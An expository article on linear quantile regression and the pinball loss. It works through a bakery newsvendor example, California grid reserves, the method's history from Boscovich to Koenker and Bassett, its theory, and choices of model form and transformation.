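# Pinball loss and linear quantile regression: estimating conditional quantiles, and where the linear form falls short

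## Quantile forecasts and the origins of quantile regression

Quantile regression is a group of statistical methods for estimating how the quantiles of an outcome, such as its median or 90th percentile, depend on known variables called predictors. Ordinary regression forecasts the mean instead. The linear version of quantile regression forecasts each quantile as a weighted sum of the predictors. It finds the weights by minimising the pinball loss, which multiplies the absolute error by one factor when the forecast is too low and by another when it is too high. Two economists, Gilbert Bassett and Roger Koenker, published the method in 1978, and its use has since spread widely. Koenker and Hallock's *Quantile Regression* (2001) applies it to chief executives' pay, household spending on food and the birthweight of infants. California's grid operator now uses it to decide how much spare generating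 capacity to buy.

### When the average is the wrong forecast

A baker decides each evening how many loaves to bake for the next day. Each leftover loaf costs him 1, and each loaf he is short costs him 3 in lost profit and goodwill. Over ten past days, customers asked for 20, 22, 23, 25, 26, 28, 30, 34, 42 and 60 loaves (sorted by size), an average of 31. Baking 31 every day would have left him 43 loaves short in total on the busy days and 43 left over on the quiet ones, at a cost of 172. Baking 34 every day would have cost 166, the lowest total for any fixed number.

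That 34 is the 75th percentile of demand follows from the ratio of the baker's costs. Koenker's 2005 textbook, *Quantile Regression*, uses the same ratio as an example: if an underestimate costs three times as much as an overestimate, the best single forecast is the 75th percentile. Operations researchers call the baker's choice the newsvendor problem. The online reference page *Newsvendor problem* gives the rule for any pair of costs. The best amount to stock is the quantile of demand at level $c_u/(c_u+c_o)$, where $c_u$ is the cost of one unit too few and $c_o$ the cost of one unit too many. Here that level is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

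The exact definitions are short. The distribution function of an outcome $Y$ is

$$F(y) = P(Y \le y),$$

the probability that the outcome falls at or below $y$. In the baker's record $F(30) = 0.7$, because demand was 30 or less on seven days of the ten. The quantile at level τ, where τ is a probability between 0 and 1, is the smallest $y$ at which $F(y)$ reaches at least τ. On these ten days $F$ first gets to 0.75 at 34 loaves, where it jumps from 0.7 to 0.8. The median is the quantile at τ = 0.5, which is 26. (Any number from 26 to 28 would split the days evenly, which is why the definition needs the word "smallest".)

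Now suppose the four busiest days were all Saturdays. A conditional quantile is a quantile of the outcome's distribution given the predictors, and here the only predictor is the kind of day. The 0.75 quantile is 26 loaves for a weekday and 42 for a Saturday. Baking 34 loaves every day meets demand on eight of the ten days, but only on two of the four Saturdays. The forecast is too high for weekdays and too low for Saturdays, which the overall success rate does not show.

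Grid operators have a similar problem with higher stakes. California's operator, CAISO, has to use its controllable plants to serve net load, which is demand minus the output of wind and solar farms. A plan that schedules exactly the median forecast of net load will fall short about half the time, even if the median is forecast perfectly. According to ESIG's *An Imbalance Reserve Product to Manage Uncertainty* (2024), a set of answers to webinar questions, one of CAISO's day-ahead planning steps started from the median because its designers, working before wind and solar were large, wanted to balance reliability against cost. Starting from the 90th percentile would have meant paying for plants that usually weren't needed. As wind and solar grew, staff began adding a margin by hand.

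CAISO's remedy was a new product, the imbalance reserve, which is capacity bought a day ahead that can raise or lower output if net load departs from the forecast. ESIG reports that the operator sets the amounts by applying quantile regression to past forecast errors to estimate their 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles for every hour. The 97.5th percentile becomes the upward reserve and the 2.5th the downward reserve. CAISO (2025) describes two stages of quantile regression, first on the separate components and then on net demand.

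The operator has bought these reserves since 1 May 2026, in a day-ahead market that also includes the two areas run by the utility PacifiCorp. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Department of Market Monitoring report*, puts the payments from May to July at about $10.6 million. The requirements were highest in the morning and evening, when solar output rises or falls, so the amounts follow the uncertainty through the day. Manual additions by CAISO's staff averaged 125 megawatts in July 2026, down from 835 a year earlier. The drop is consistent with the reserve's purpose, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

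Two quantile forecasts used this way form a prediction interval. The range from the 0.025 quantile to the 0.975 quantile should contain the outcome with probability 95%, leaving 2.5% on each side. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval, or at or below a single quantile forecast. For a forecast at τ = 0.9, coverage should be near 90%. Coverage can be right overall but wrong for every kind of day, as the baker's Saturdays show.

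Conditioning helps only if the predictors are related to the outcome. Until February 2023, CAISO sized a related real-time reserve with what it called the histogram method, which took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of forecast errors for the same hour on recent days. These are unconditional quantiles. It then switched to quantile regression on forecasts of load, solar and wind. Jeong (2023), in *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty*, rebuilt the new model for the operator's market monitor and found little gain. Only 35% of the weights in the 15-minute version were statistically distinguishable from zero, and the resulting reserves were similar to the old ones. This similarity is expected when predictors are weak, because conditional quantiles then differ little from unconditional ones. The finding applies to the 2023 real-time model and does not establish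 how well the day-ahead version performs.

### Two ways to fit a line

The baker could sort his ten days into two piles and take a quantile of each. That stops working when a predictor is a temperature or a price, because hardly any two days share the same value. Linear regression instead assumes a simple relationship, in which the forecast is $a + bx$ for one predictor $x$, or a longer weighted sum for several. Fitting the model means choosing weights that keep the total error on past data small, where each error is the gap between outcome and forecast. Different ways of totalling the errors can lead to different weights.

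Least squares, the usual choice, minimises the sum of squared errors, while least absolute deviations (LAD) minimises the sum of absolute errors. If the model has no predictors and forecasts the same number every day, the mean minimises the squared errors and the median minimises the absolute errors. The median does so because raising the forecast by one loaf adds one to the error on each day below it and subtracts one from the error on each day above it, so the total keeps falling until as many days lie below the forecast as above. With predictors, least squares estimates the conditional mean and LAD the conditional median, provided that the true mean or median is a weighted sum of the predictors.

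For the bakery, let $x$ be 1 on Saturdays and 0 on weekdays. Least squares gives 24 + 17.5$x$, which reproduces the two averages, 24 and 41.5. LAD gives 23 + 11$x$ (again taking the smaller value where several fit equally well). So a Saturday adds 17.5 loaves to mean demand and 11 to the median. Both figures are correct, and they differ because Saturday demand has a long upper tail, which raises the mean but not the median. If the record day had brought requests for 160 loaves instead of 60, the least-squares forecast for Saturdays would rise from 41.5 to 66.5, and the LAD forecast would stay at 34.

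People often recommend LAD for this resistance to outliers. For forecasting, it is more useful to know that the measure of error determines which feature of the distribution the line estimates. That feature need not be the mean or the median. The 0.75 quantiles in the bakery example lie on their own line, 26 + 16$x$, which a linear quantile regression at τ = 0.75 would estimate.

Koenker gives three reasons why least squares dominates applied work: it is easy to compute, it is in a certain sense the best method if the errors are normally distributed, and it is a general way to estimate conditional means. He finds the third reason the most convincing and considers the second something of an afterthought, even for Gauss. But he also repeats a complaint that the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey made in 1977, that a curve of averages describes a set of distributions as incompletely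 as a mean describes a single distribution. They remarked that people could also compute curves for various percentage points but ordinarily did not.

### From the shape of the earth to regression quantiles

LAD is the older of the two methods by about half a century. In the 1750s Roger Boscovich, a Jesuit scholar from Dubrovnik, wanted to know how far the earth departs from a sphere. Newton had argued that its rotation should make it bulge at the equator and flatten at the poles, in which case one degree of latitude should cover more ground the nearer one gets to a pole. Surveyors had measured the length of a degree at five places. Koenker reprints the figures, in toises (a toise is about 1.95 metres):

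| Place | sin² of latitude | Length of one degree |
|---|---|---|
| Quito | 0 | 56,751 |
| Cape of Good Hope | 0.2987 | 57,037 |
| Rome | 0.4648 | 56,979 |
| Paris | 0.5762 | 57,074 |
| Lapland | 0.8386 | 57,422 |

For short arcs the length is close to $a + b\sin^2(\text{latitude})$, and the flattening of the earth is about $b/3a$. Any two places determine a line, so five places give ten lines, and the ten disagree badly. The one through Rome and the Cape even slopes the wrong way. Boscovich first averaged the slopes. All ten together give a flattening of about 1/255, and leaving out the two smallest raises it to 1/198. (The book by Koenker prints the first figure as 1/155, which does not fit the measurements in the table.)

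His second attempt, which Koenker and Bassett (1985) date to 1757 in *On Boscovich's Estimator*, was a real fitting rule that minimised the sum of absolute errors, subject to the constraint that the errors average zero. The constraint forces the line through the centre of the data, the point whose coordinates are the two averages, so only the slope remains to be found. Pierre-Simon Laplace later recast the search as a weighted median. The line from the centre to each observation has a slope, which is weighted by the observation's horizontal distance from the centre. The solution is the slope at which the running total of the weights, added in order of slope, passes half the total weight. Here the ordered slopes belong to Rome, the Cape, Paris, Quito and Lapland, and the running total passes half at Quito, where the slope is about 692 toises, implying a flattening of roughly 1/246.

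The procedure takes its slope from a median and its intercept from a mean. Francis Edgeworth, the economist who revived it in 1888 after almost a century of neglect, called it a "remarkable hybrid". By then least squares, which Legendre had published in 1805, was the standard method. Least squares gives a slope of 723 on these five points. Edgeworth doubted that it should be the standard. The case for the mean assumed that errors came from one normal distribution. He showed that if they come in equal parts from two normal distributions, one with more than 2.25 times the spread of the other, the median is more precise than the mean in large samples.

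So Edgeworth dropped the constraint and chose both the intercept and the slope by minimizing the sum of absolute errors. This "double median" method is LAD in its modern form. On Boscovich's data, it gives the line through Quito and Lapland, with a slope of about 800, and reduces the sum of absolute errors from 339 to 329. The line was hard to compute. Edgeworth later admitted that his geometric procedure required "the attention of a mathematician", and more than that when there were many unknowns.

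In the same year, Edgeworth wrote a paper on how much a bank should hold in reserve against withdrawals. As in the baker's problem, holding too little does not cost the same as holding too much. In his 2005 book, Koenker named a 1964 paper by Fox and Rubin as the earliest he knew of to obtain quantiles from unequal linear costs, but in *Quantile regression 40 years on* (2017) he traced the idea back at least to Edgeworth's banking paper. Edgeworth thus had a regression method for the median and a cost function for all the other quantiles, but apparently never combined them.

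The double median received little attention until the 1950s, when researchers recognised least absolute deviations (LAD) as a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers could by then solve routinely. Kenneth Arrow and Marvin Hoffenberg used it in 1959 to estimate how much one industry buys from another. These amounts cannot be negative, and a linear program can enforce that. According to Koenker, the computing was still unfamiliar, and there was no theory for judging how precise the estimates were. As far as he knows, nobody had thought it worthwhile to fit any quantile other than the median.

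In the mid-1970s, Koenker and Bassett began replacing the absolute error in LAD with the asymmetric version, which made LAD the special case τ = 0.5. They noticed that, as long as the model contains an intercept, about a share τ of the observations falls below the fitted line. A sample quantile divides a list of numbers in the same way, which suggested that the fitted lines were its counterpart in regression. It was harder to establish how precise the estimates were. *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978), which most of the literature cites with the names reversed, did this by working out how the estimates vary in large samples.

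Koenker applies quantile regression to Boscovich's five measurements and finds that, across all values of τ, it selects only four of the ten possible lines through pairs of points. For τ below 0.21, the fitted line passes through Quito and Rome, with no observation below it. From 0.21 to 0.48, it passes through Quito and Paris. The LAD line, through Quito and Lapland, is next, and at the highest levels the fitted line passes through the Cape and Lapland, with no observation above it. The lines move up through the data as τ rises, though five points are far too few to estimate a 90th percentile reliably.

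Econometricians mostly call the asymmetric error the "check function", as the textbook chapter *Quantile Regression and Distributional Methods* does, while forecasters call it "pinball loss". It is also called "tick loss" or "quantile loss".

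## Why minimising the pinball loss yields a quantile

Let $y$ be the outcome, $q$ the forecast and $u = y - q$ the error, which is positive when the forecast was too low. The pinball loss at quantile level τ is

$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,(\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u<0\}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{u<0\}$ equals 1 if $u$ is below zero and 0 otherwise. If the outcome lies above the forecast, the bracket is τ and the loss is τ times the error. If the outcome lies below, the bracket is τ − 1, which is negative like the error itself, so the loss is (1 − τ) times the error's size. At τ = 0.9, an outcome 10 units above the forecast costs 9 and an outcome 10 units below costs 1.

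At τ = 0.5 the two factors are equal and the loss is $|u|/2$, half the absolute error that LAD minimises. Multiplying every loss by a positive constant does not change which forecast has the smallest total, so only the ratio of τ to 1 − τ matters. At τ = 0.75 that ratio is three to one, the same as the ratio of the baker's costs.

### The first-order condition

Suppose for now that the outcome $Y$ has a finite mean and a continuous distribution function $F$, so that no single value has positive probability. Write $L(q)$ for the expected loss $E[\rho_\tau(Y-q)]$ of the forecast $q$, and raise the forecast by a small amount $h$. Every outcome above $q + h$ is now closer to the forecast by $h$, which saves $\tau h$. Every outcome at or below $q$ is now further away by $h$, which costs $(1-\tau)h$. The outcomes between $q$ and $q+h$ change the loss by no more than $h$ each, and their probability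 shrinks to zero as $h$ does, so they drop out of the limit. Dividing the total change by $h$ and letting $h$ go to zero gives

$$L'(q) = (1-\tau)F(q) - \tau\,(1-F(q)) = F(q) - \tau .$$

The derivative of the expected loss is zero where $F(q) = \tau$, which is the condition that defines the quantile. Since $F$ never decreases, the expected loss falls while $F(q)$ is below $\tau$ and rises once $F(q)$ is above it, so this point is a minimum. *Quantile methods* (Arellano, 2009) also gives the second derivative, which is the density $f(q)$. The expected loss therefore curves sharply around its minimum if outcomes are dense there, and is nearly flat if they are sparse.

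The same condition means that the upward and downward pulls on the forecast balance. Each outcome above the forecast pulls it up with weight τ, and each outcome below pulls it down with weight 1 − τ, regardless of distance. At τ = 0.75, an outcome above has three times the weight of one below, so the pulls balance when three times as many outcomes lie below the forecast as above it, which puts 75% of them below. With squared error, the pull grows with distance, and the balance point is the mean.

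Choosing a loss without considering which forecast minimises its expected value can give odd results. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value. One forecaster knew the process exactly and issued the true mean each day, while another issued 0.05 every day. The first had a lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the second had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. A third forecaster, who issued the true median, had an average absolute error of 0.86.

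### Five outcomes

The outcomes 10, 20, 30, 40 and 150 have a mean of 50 and a median of 30. The table gives the total pinball loss over these outcomes for several forecasts, with τ = 0.75.

| Forecast | Loss from outcomes above | Loss from outcomes below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 2.5 | 122.5 |
| 30 | 97.5 | 7.5 | 105 |
| 40 | 82.5 | 15 | 97.5 |
| 50 | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| 150 | 0 | 125 | 125 |

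The lowest total is at 40. No value between the listed ones gives a lower total, because the total changes at a constant rate between neighbouring outcomes. Just below 40, three outcomes lie below the forecast and two above, so raising the forecast by one unit changes the total by 3 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.75. Just above 40, the change is 4 × 0.25 − 0.75 = +0.25, so the total has a corner at 40 rather than a smooth minimum.

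No forecast here has exactly 75% of the outcomes at or below it, since the share jumps from 60% to 80% at 40. The general condition, which also covers distributions with jumps, is

$$P(Y<q) \le \tau \le P(Y\le q).$$

Jumps in the distribution function matter in practice when one value is very common. If 60% of days are dry, the 0.3 quantile of daily rainfall is zero, and rainfall is at or below that quantile on 60% of days. A forecast of zero is correct even though its coverage is twice the stated level.

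If the largest outcome rises from 150 to 1,500, the total loss increases to 1,110 at 40 and to 1,117.5 at 30. The gap is still 7.5 and the minimiser is still 40, while the mean goes from 50 to 320. Koenker describes this property as locality, meaning that outcomes on either side of a quantile can move without changing it as long as none of them crosses it. Locality gives no protection when the level is so high that the quantile is itself one of the extreme values. At τ = 0.9 the minimiser is the largest outcome, so it also rises from 150 to 1,500.

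Squaring the errors but keeping the weights τ and 1 − τ gives the expectile, which equals the mean at τ = 0.5. According to *Expectile Asymptotics* (2015), the expectile is always unique when the mean is finite but lacks the robustness of a quantile. The 0.75 expectile of the five outcomes is about 79, and it rises to about 657 when 150 becomes 1,500, because an expectile depends on how far away the outcomes lie, while a quantile depends only on how many lie on each side.

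### When several forecasts tie

At τ = 0.8 the same five outcomes have no single best forecast. Every forecast from 40 to 150 gives the minimum total loss of 100, because the four lower outcomes, with weight 0.2 each, balance the highest, with weight 0.8. The distribution function is flat at 0.8 between these two values.

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, treat the entire interval as the quantile and accept any number in it. Koenker and Arellano take the smallest, as in the baker's record. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, prove that the minimisers of the expected loss are exactly the numbers in this interval, including its endpoints, so a number chosen under either convention minimises the expected loss.

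The baker has such a tie on Saturdays, when customers asked for 30, 34, 42 and 60 loaves. Baking 42 leaves him with 20 loaves too many over the four days and 18 too few, at a cost of 20 + 3 × 18 = 74. Baking 60 leaves 74 too many and none short, which also costs 74, though the larger batch would have met demand on all four Saturdays and the smaller on three. Two correct programs can therefore return different forecasts. With a long record of a continuous outcome, the interval of tied forecasts is usually too narrow to matter, except at high quantile levels, where neighbouring outcomes may be far apart.

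### The newsvendor rule

The rule that gave the baker his 34 loaves now takes one line to derive. Let $a$ be the cost of each unit short, $b$ the cost of each unit left over, and $(z)^+$ the value of $z$ when positive and zero otherwise. An order of $q$ units costs

$$a\,(Y-q)^+ + b\,(q-Y)^+ = (a+b)\,\rho_\tau(Y-q), \qquad \tau = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The cost is a pinball loss times a constant, so the order with the lowest expected cost is the $a/(a+b)$ quantile of demand.

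Both costs have to be measured relative to an order that exactly matches demand. If the vendor buys newspapers for 5 and sells them for 7, he loses 2 in profit for each paper he is short and 5 for each one left unsold. He should therefore stock the 2/7 quantile of demand, well below the median. If he counted the full price of 7 as the cost of a shortage, he would stock the 7/12 quantile, which is above the median.

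It is easy to overstate the cost of being short, which should include only the extra cost compared with having foreseen the demand. *The big data newsvendor* (Ban and Rudin, 2019) applies the rule to nurse staffing in the emergency room of a British teaching hospital, assuming that an agency nurse costs 2.5 times a regular nurse's wage. The paper sets the two costs in the ratio 2.5 to 1, which gives a quantile level of 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71. But a hospital that had foreseen the demand would still have paid a regular nurse, so on wages alone, being one nurse short costs only the extra 1.5, and the level is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Harm to patients from understaffing could still justify the higher level.

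The rule also assumes that the tenth missing loaf costs as much as the first. This can be relaxed somewhat. Gneiting sets out a wider class of losses,

$$(\mathbf{1}\{q\ge y\}-\tau)\,(g(q)-g(y)),$$

where $g$ is any increasing function, and $g(y) = y$ gives the pinball loss. Taking $g$ to be the logarithm makes the cost depend on the ratio of demand to stock instead of the difference. The best forecast is still the τ quantile, provided the expected value of $g(Y)$ is finite, because an increasing function changes the distances between outcomes and forecast but never which side an outcome is on. For the five outcomes at τ = 0.75, the answer with logarithms is again 40. Under mild regularity conditions, only losses of this form (with $g$ allowed to have flat stretches) have the τ quantile as a best forecast for every distribution on a bounded range, a result that Gneiting credits to Thomson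 and Saerens. A cost that grows with the square of the shortage is outside the class, and the quantile is then in general the wrong order.

### Adding predictors

With predictors $X$, the forecast becomes a function $g(X)$, and the quantity to minimise is the average loss over all values of the predictors:

$$E[\rho_\tau(Y-g(X))] = E\big[\,E[\rho_\tau(Y-g(X))\mid X]\,\big].$$

The inner expectation is the expected loss among cases with the same $X$. If $g$ can be any function, its value at one $x$ does not restrict its value at another, so we can minimise the inner expectation separately at each $x$. This is the problem solved above, with the conditional distribution of $Y$ in place of $F$, so the solution at each $x$ is the conditional quantile.

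The bakery has only two kinds of day, so choosing a function means choosing two numbers. Baking 26 loaves on weekdays and 42 on Saturdays would have cost 20 + 74 = 94 over the ten days, against 166 for the best fixed number, 34. More data would not remove the fixed number's disadvantage. For two models of demand, one with two distinct populations, Ban and Rudin prove that an order based on past demand alone does not converge to the best order, no matter how long the record is, while an order that uses the predictors does.

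They also measured the gain at the hospital, fitting the models to sixteen weeks of patient counts at two-hour intervals and testing them on 672 later periods. A linear quantile regression on the day of the week, the time of day and the previous twelve days' demand had costs 12.9% below those of a benchmark they consider typical of current practice, a separate quantile for each day of the week. Adding more predictors and a penalty on large weights raised the saving to 22.9%. The benchmark did not use the time of day, though, so a simple table of quantiles by day and hour might have captured part of the saving.

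A linear model cannot choose its value at each $x$ separately. It has one intercept $\beta_0$ and one slope $\beta_1$ for all cases, and the conditions for the minimum are correspondingly fewer. For a continuous outcome, Arellano's derivatives for the linear case come to

$$P(Y\le \beta_0+\beta_1X)=\tau, \qquad E\big[X\,(\mathbf{1}\{Y\le\beta_0+\beta_1X\}-\tau)\big]=0 .$$

The first condition makes coverage equal τ on average, and the second rules out a linear trend in coverage as $X$ rises. The conditional quantile has coverage τ at every $x$, but a line can meet both conditions without having that property. For example, its coverage could be too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends.

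If the conditional quantile is a line, minimising the expected loss over lines finds it, because it has the lowest expected loss of all functions. This is always the case with a single yes-or-no predictor, because a line can pass through any two points. If the conditional quantile is curved, the best line is a compromise between fitting well at different values of $x$.

### Outcomes without a finite mean

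The derivation assumed that $Y$ has a finite mean. Some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the Cauchy, have no finite mean because their tails fall off too slowly. The Cauchy distribution's quantiles are well defined, but its expected pinball loss is infinite for every forecast, so minimising that loss can't identify a quantile.

The repair is to subtract the loss of a fixed forecast, usually zero, and to minimise the expected value of

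$$\rho_\tau(Y-q)-\rho_\tau(Y).$$

The subtracted term does not involve $q$, so it does not affect the comparison between forecasts. The difference is at most $\max(\tau,1-\tau)\,|q|$ in absolute value, however extreme the outcome, so its expected value is always finite. *Universal Consistency and Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines* (2017) traces this subtraction to work by Peter Huber in 1967.

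For the five outcomes at τ = 0.75, forecasting zero gives a total loss of 187.5 and forecasting 40 gives 97.5, so the modified total at 40 is 97.5 − 187.5 = −90. If 1,500 replaces 150, the modified total is still 1,110 − 1,200 = −90, because an outcome that is positive and above the forecast contributes −τ$q$ to the modified loss, whatever its size.

*Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (Leroux, Dombry and Sabourin, 2026) extends the argument to predictors. It proves that the conditional quantile $q_\tau(X)$ minimises the expected modified loss among all functions $g$ with finite $E|g(X)|$, provided that $E|q_\tau(X)|$ is also finite. The outcome $Y$ need not have a mean. For example, if $Y$ has no mean but is independent of $X$, its conditional quantile is a constant, so the condition holds.

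This modification requires no change to software, because the total loss on a finite set of data is always finite, and subtracting a constant from it does not change the fitted weights. The modification gives those weights a well-defined target when the outcome has no mean.

### From nearly minimal loss to a nearly correct quantile

A model fitted to a sample will not attain the minimum expected loss exactly, and a forecast whose loss is close to the minimum need not be close to the quantile. For the five outcomes at τ = 0.79, the best forecast is 40, with a total loss of 99.5. A forecast of 150 is 110 units too high, but its total loss is 105, less than 6% more. No outcomes lie between 40 and 150, and raising the forecast through this gap adds only slightly more loss for the outcomes below it than it removes for those above.

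Integrating the derivative $F(q)-\tau$ shows what controls the distance. The expected loss of a forecast $q$ exceeds the minimum by

$$L(q)-L(q_\tau)=\int_{q_\tau}^{q}(F(s)-\tau)\,ds \approx \tfrac12 f(q_\tau)\,(q-q_\tau)^2,$$

where $q_\tau$ is the quantile and the approximation holds for a smooth distribution and a forecast close to $q_\tau$. Turned round, the distance is about $\sqrt{2\times\text{excess}/f(q_\tau)}$. If the density at the quantile is a hundred times lower, the same excess loss allows a forecast ten times as far away.

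Steinwart and Christmann turn this into a guarantee for models with predictors. Let $R(g)$ be the expected pinball loss of a function $g$, and $R^*$ the smallest expected loss of any function. In its most useful case, their result needs the following conditions:

- For almost every $x$, the outcome lies between −1 and 1, as does the forecast $g(x)$. Any other bounded range will do after rescaling.
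- For almost every $x$, the conditional quantile is unique and there are outcomes close to it on both sides. Precisely, there are a positive number $m(x)$ and a width $w(x)$, greater than 0 and at most 2, such that for every distance $s$ up to $w(x)$, the outcome falls less than $s$ above the quantile with probability at least $m(x)\,s$, and likewise below.
- The product $m(x)\,w(x)$ is at least some constant $c>0$ for almost every $x$.

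It then follows that

$$\sqrt{E\big[(g(X)-q_\tau(X))^2\big]}\;\le\;2\,\sqrt{\frac{R(g)-R^*}{c}} .$$

As a check, suppose the outcome is uniform between −1 and 1 whatever the predictors, and τ = 0.5. The true median is 0, and the density and $c$ are both 0.5. A constant forecast of 0.1 has an excess loss of 0.0025, so by the inequality its error is at most 0.14. The actual error is 0.1, so the bound is reasonably tight.

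The full theorem also allows $m(x)\,w(x)$ to come arbitrarily close to zero for rare values of $x$, but it then bounds a weaker measure of average distance. It covers quantiles that are intervals by measuring the distance to the nearest point of the interval. It also replaces the square root with other powers. If a positive share of outcomes sits exactly at the quantile, and τ is not at the edge of the resulting jump in the distribution function, the distance is at most proportional to the excess loss. If the density falls to zero at the quantile, the bound has a higher-order root and is therefore weaker.

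The condition on density is hard to avoid, though papers state it differently. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) assumes a density of at least some $\mu>0$ over the whole bounded range and gets a simpler bound, with the mean squared distance at most $2/\mu$ times the excess loss. *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (2025) obtains a similar bound without requiring a minimum density everywhere. At levels such as 0.99, outcomes near the quantile are usually sparse, so under any of these versions a small excess loss only loosely limits the error in the forecast.

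Boundedness is the more restrictive requirement, and Steinwart and Christmann call it crucial. A wind farm's output is bounded because it lies between zero and the farm's capacity. Daily demand for bread has no obvious upper limit, and a bound on financial losses would often be artificial.

$R^*$ is the smallest expected loss that any function can reach. As the sample grows, a linear quantile regression approaches the smallest expected loss among lines, which equals $R^*$ only when some line is a conditional quantile. Otherwise, part of the excess loss remains however large the sample, and the bound on the distance never shrinks to zero.

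## Specifying and fitting a linear quantile model

A linear quantile regression assumes that the conditional quantile at level τ is a weighted sum of the predictors:

$$Q_\tau(Y\mid x)=x'\beta(\tau)=\beta_0(\tau)+\beta_1(\tau)\,x_1+\dots+\beta_{p-1}(\tau)\,x_{p-1}.$$

Here $x$ is the list of predictors, starting with a constant 1 for the intercept, and $\beta(\tau)$ is the matching list of $p$ coefficients. Each quantile level has its own coefficients. In the baker's record, a Saturday adds 8 loaves to the 0.25 quantile of demand, 11 to the median and 16 to the 0.75 quantile, so the Saturday coefficient rises with $\tau$.

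The linearity assumption applies to each quantile level separately. A forecaster who needs only the 0.9 quantile has to assume that this quantile is linear, but can leave the rest of the distribution unspecified. Someone who wants the whole distribution has to assume linearity at every level, which is a much stronger assumption. In both cases "linear" means linear in the coefficients, so a predictor can be a curved function of another variable, such as the square of the temperature or a spline (a smooth curve built from polynomial pieces).

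### When the linear form is exact

The simplest case is a pure shift. Suppose $Y = x'\beta + u$, where the error $u$ is independent of the predictors and has distribution function $F$. Its quantile at level τ is $F^{-1}(\tau)$, and therefore

$$Q_\tau(Y\mid x)=x'\beta+F^{-1}(\tau).$$

Only the intercept depends on τ, so the quantile lines are parallel. Fitting several quantile levels therefore gives no more information about the slopes than fitting one.

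In a location-scale model the predictors also stretch the distribution. Let $Y = x'\beta + (x'\gamma)\,u$, with $x'\gamma$ positive for every $x$ that can occur. Multiplying $u$ by a positive number multiplies its quantiles by the same number, which gives

$$Q_\tau(Y\mid x)=x'\beta+(x'\gamma)\,F^{-1}(\tau)=x'\big(\beta+\gamma F^{-1}(\tau)\big).$$

This is again linear in $x$, now with slopes that depend on τ. For example, let $Y = 10 + 2x + (1+0.5x)u$, where $u$ is standard normal and has 0.9 quantile 1.28. The 0.1 quantile of $Y$ is then 8.72 + 1.36$x$, the median is 10 + 2$x$, and the 0.9 quantile is 11.28 + 2.64$x$. The lines spread apart as $x$ grows. They meet at $x=-2$, where the spread is zero, so the model can hold only for $x>-2$.

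A linear model can be exact at one quantile level and wrong at the others. If the spread in this example grew with $\sqrt{x}$ instead, the median would still be 10 + 2$x$, because $F^{-1}(0.5)=0$, but every other quantile would be curved in $x$. Adding $\sqrt{x}$ as a predictor would make all the quantiles linear in the predictors. Choosing predictors for a 0.9 quantile therefore requires checking how both the centre and the spread of the outcome change with $x$.

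The linear form also covers changes of shape that no location-scale model can produce. For example, if the slope is the same at all levels below the median and increases with τ above it, a larger $x$ lengthens the upper tail without changing the width of the lower half of the distribution. More generally, if $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $x'\beta(\tau)$ increases with τ, then $Y=x'\beta(U)$ has exactly the assumed quantiles. The coefficients can therefore vary with τ in any way that keeps $x'\beta(\tau)$ increasing.

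In *Finite-Sample Distribution Theory and Efficient Large-Scale Inference for Online Quantile Regression*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted nine quantile levels to the logarithm of hourly pay for 715,103 American workers, with 24 coefficients for age, education, region and other characteristics. The coefficient of union membership is positive but shrinks as τ rises. Among workers with the same recorded characteristics, membership is therefore associated with a larger percentage difference in pay near the bottom of the pay distribution than near the top. A single slope would have hidden this difference. As Wei and colleagues stress, the estimates describe an association, not the effect of joining a union on pay.

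### Transforming the outcome and transforming back

If $h$ is a continuous increasing function, then

$$Q_\tau(h(Y)\mid x)=h\big(Q_\tau(Y\mid x)\big).$$

This property is called equivariance. It holds because an increasing function keeps outcomes in the same order, so the share of outcomes at or below a value stays the same when both the outcomes and the value are transformed. A forecaster can therefore fit a line to the logarithm of the outcome and take the exponential of the forecast. On the four Saturdays, customers asked for 30, 34, 42 and 60 loaves. The 0.75 quantile of the logarithms is ln 42, and its exponential is 42, the 0.75 quantile of demand. The exponential of the average logarithm is 40.0, while average demand was 41.5. Means are not equivariant under curved transformations, so a forecaster who models the mean of the logarithm needs a further correction that depends on the distribution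 of the errors.

The choice of scale still matters despite equivariance. Fitting a line to ln $Y$ assumes that the quantile of $Y$ is $\exp(x'\beta(\tau))$, which changes by a fixed percentage for each unit increase in a predictor, whereas fitting a line to $Y$ assumes that the quantile changes by a fixed amount. With a continuous predictor, at most one of these models is right unless the slope is zero. Logarithms are the natural choice when errors grow in proportion to the level of $Y$, as they often do with prices and sales.

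Electricity prices raise a further difficulty, since they can fall below zero, where the logarithm does not exist. The inverse hyperbolic sine,

$$\operatorname{asinh}(y)=\ln\!\big(y+\sqrt{y^2+1}\big),$$

behaves like a logarithm for large positive values, like its mirror image for large negative ones, and almost like $y$ itself near zero. The hyperbolic sine reverses it. What counts as "near zero" depends on the units, so it makes sense to divide prices by a typical deviation before transforming them.

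In the Box-Cox family, $h(y)=(y^\lambda-1)/\lambda$ for positive $y$, the parameter λ controls the degree of bending. With λ fixed in advance, the fit is an ordinary quantile regression. Estimating λ as well is harder, because λ changes the units of the loss on the transformed scale, so the λ with the smallest loss there is not necessarily the best. Koenker describes a proposal by Machado and Mata that compares losses on the original scale, where the quantile is $(\lambda x'\beta+1)^{1/\lambda}$, and notes that $\lambda x'\beta+1$ can be negative for some observations. For forecasting, it is usually enough to compare a few candidate transformations on later data.

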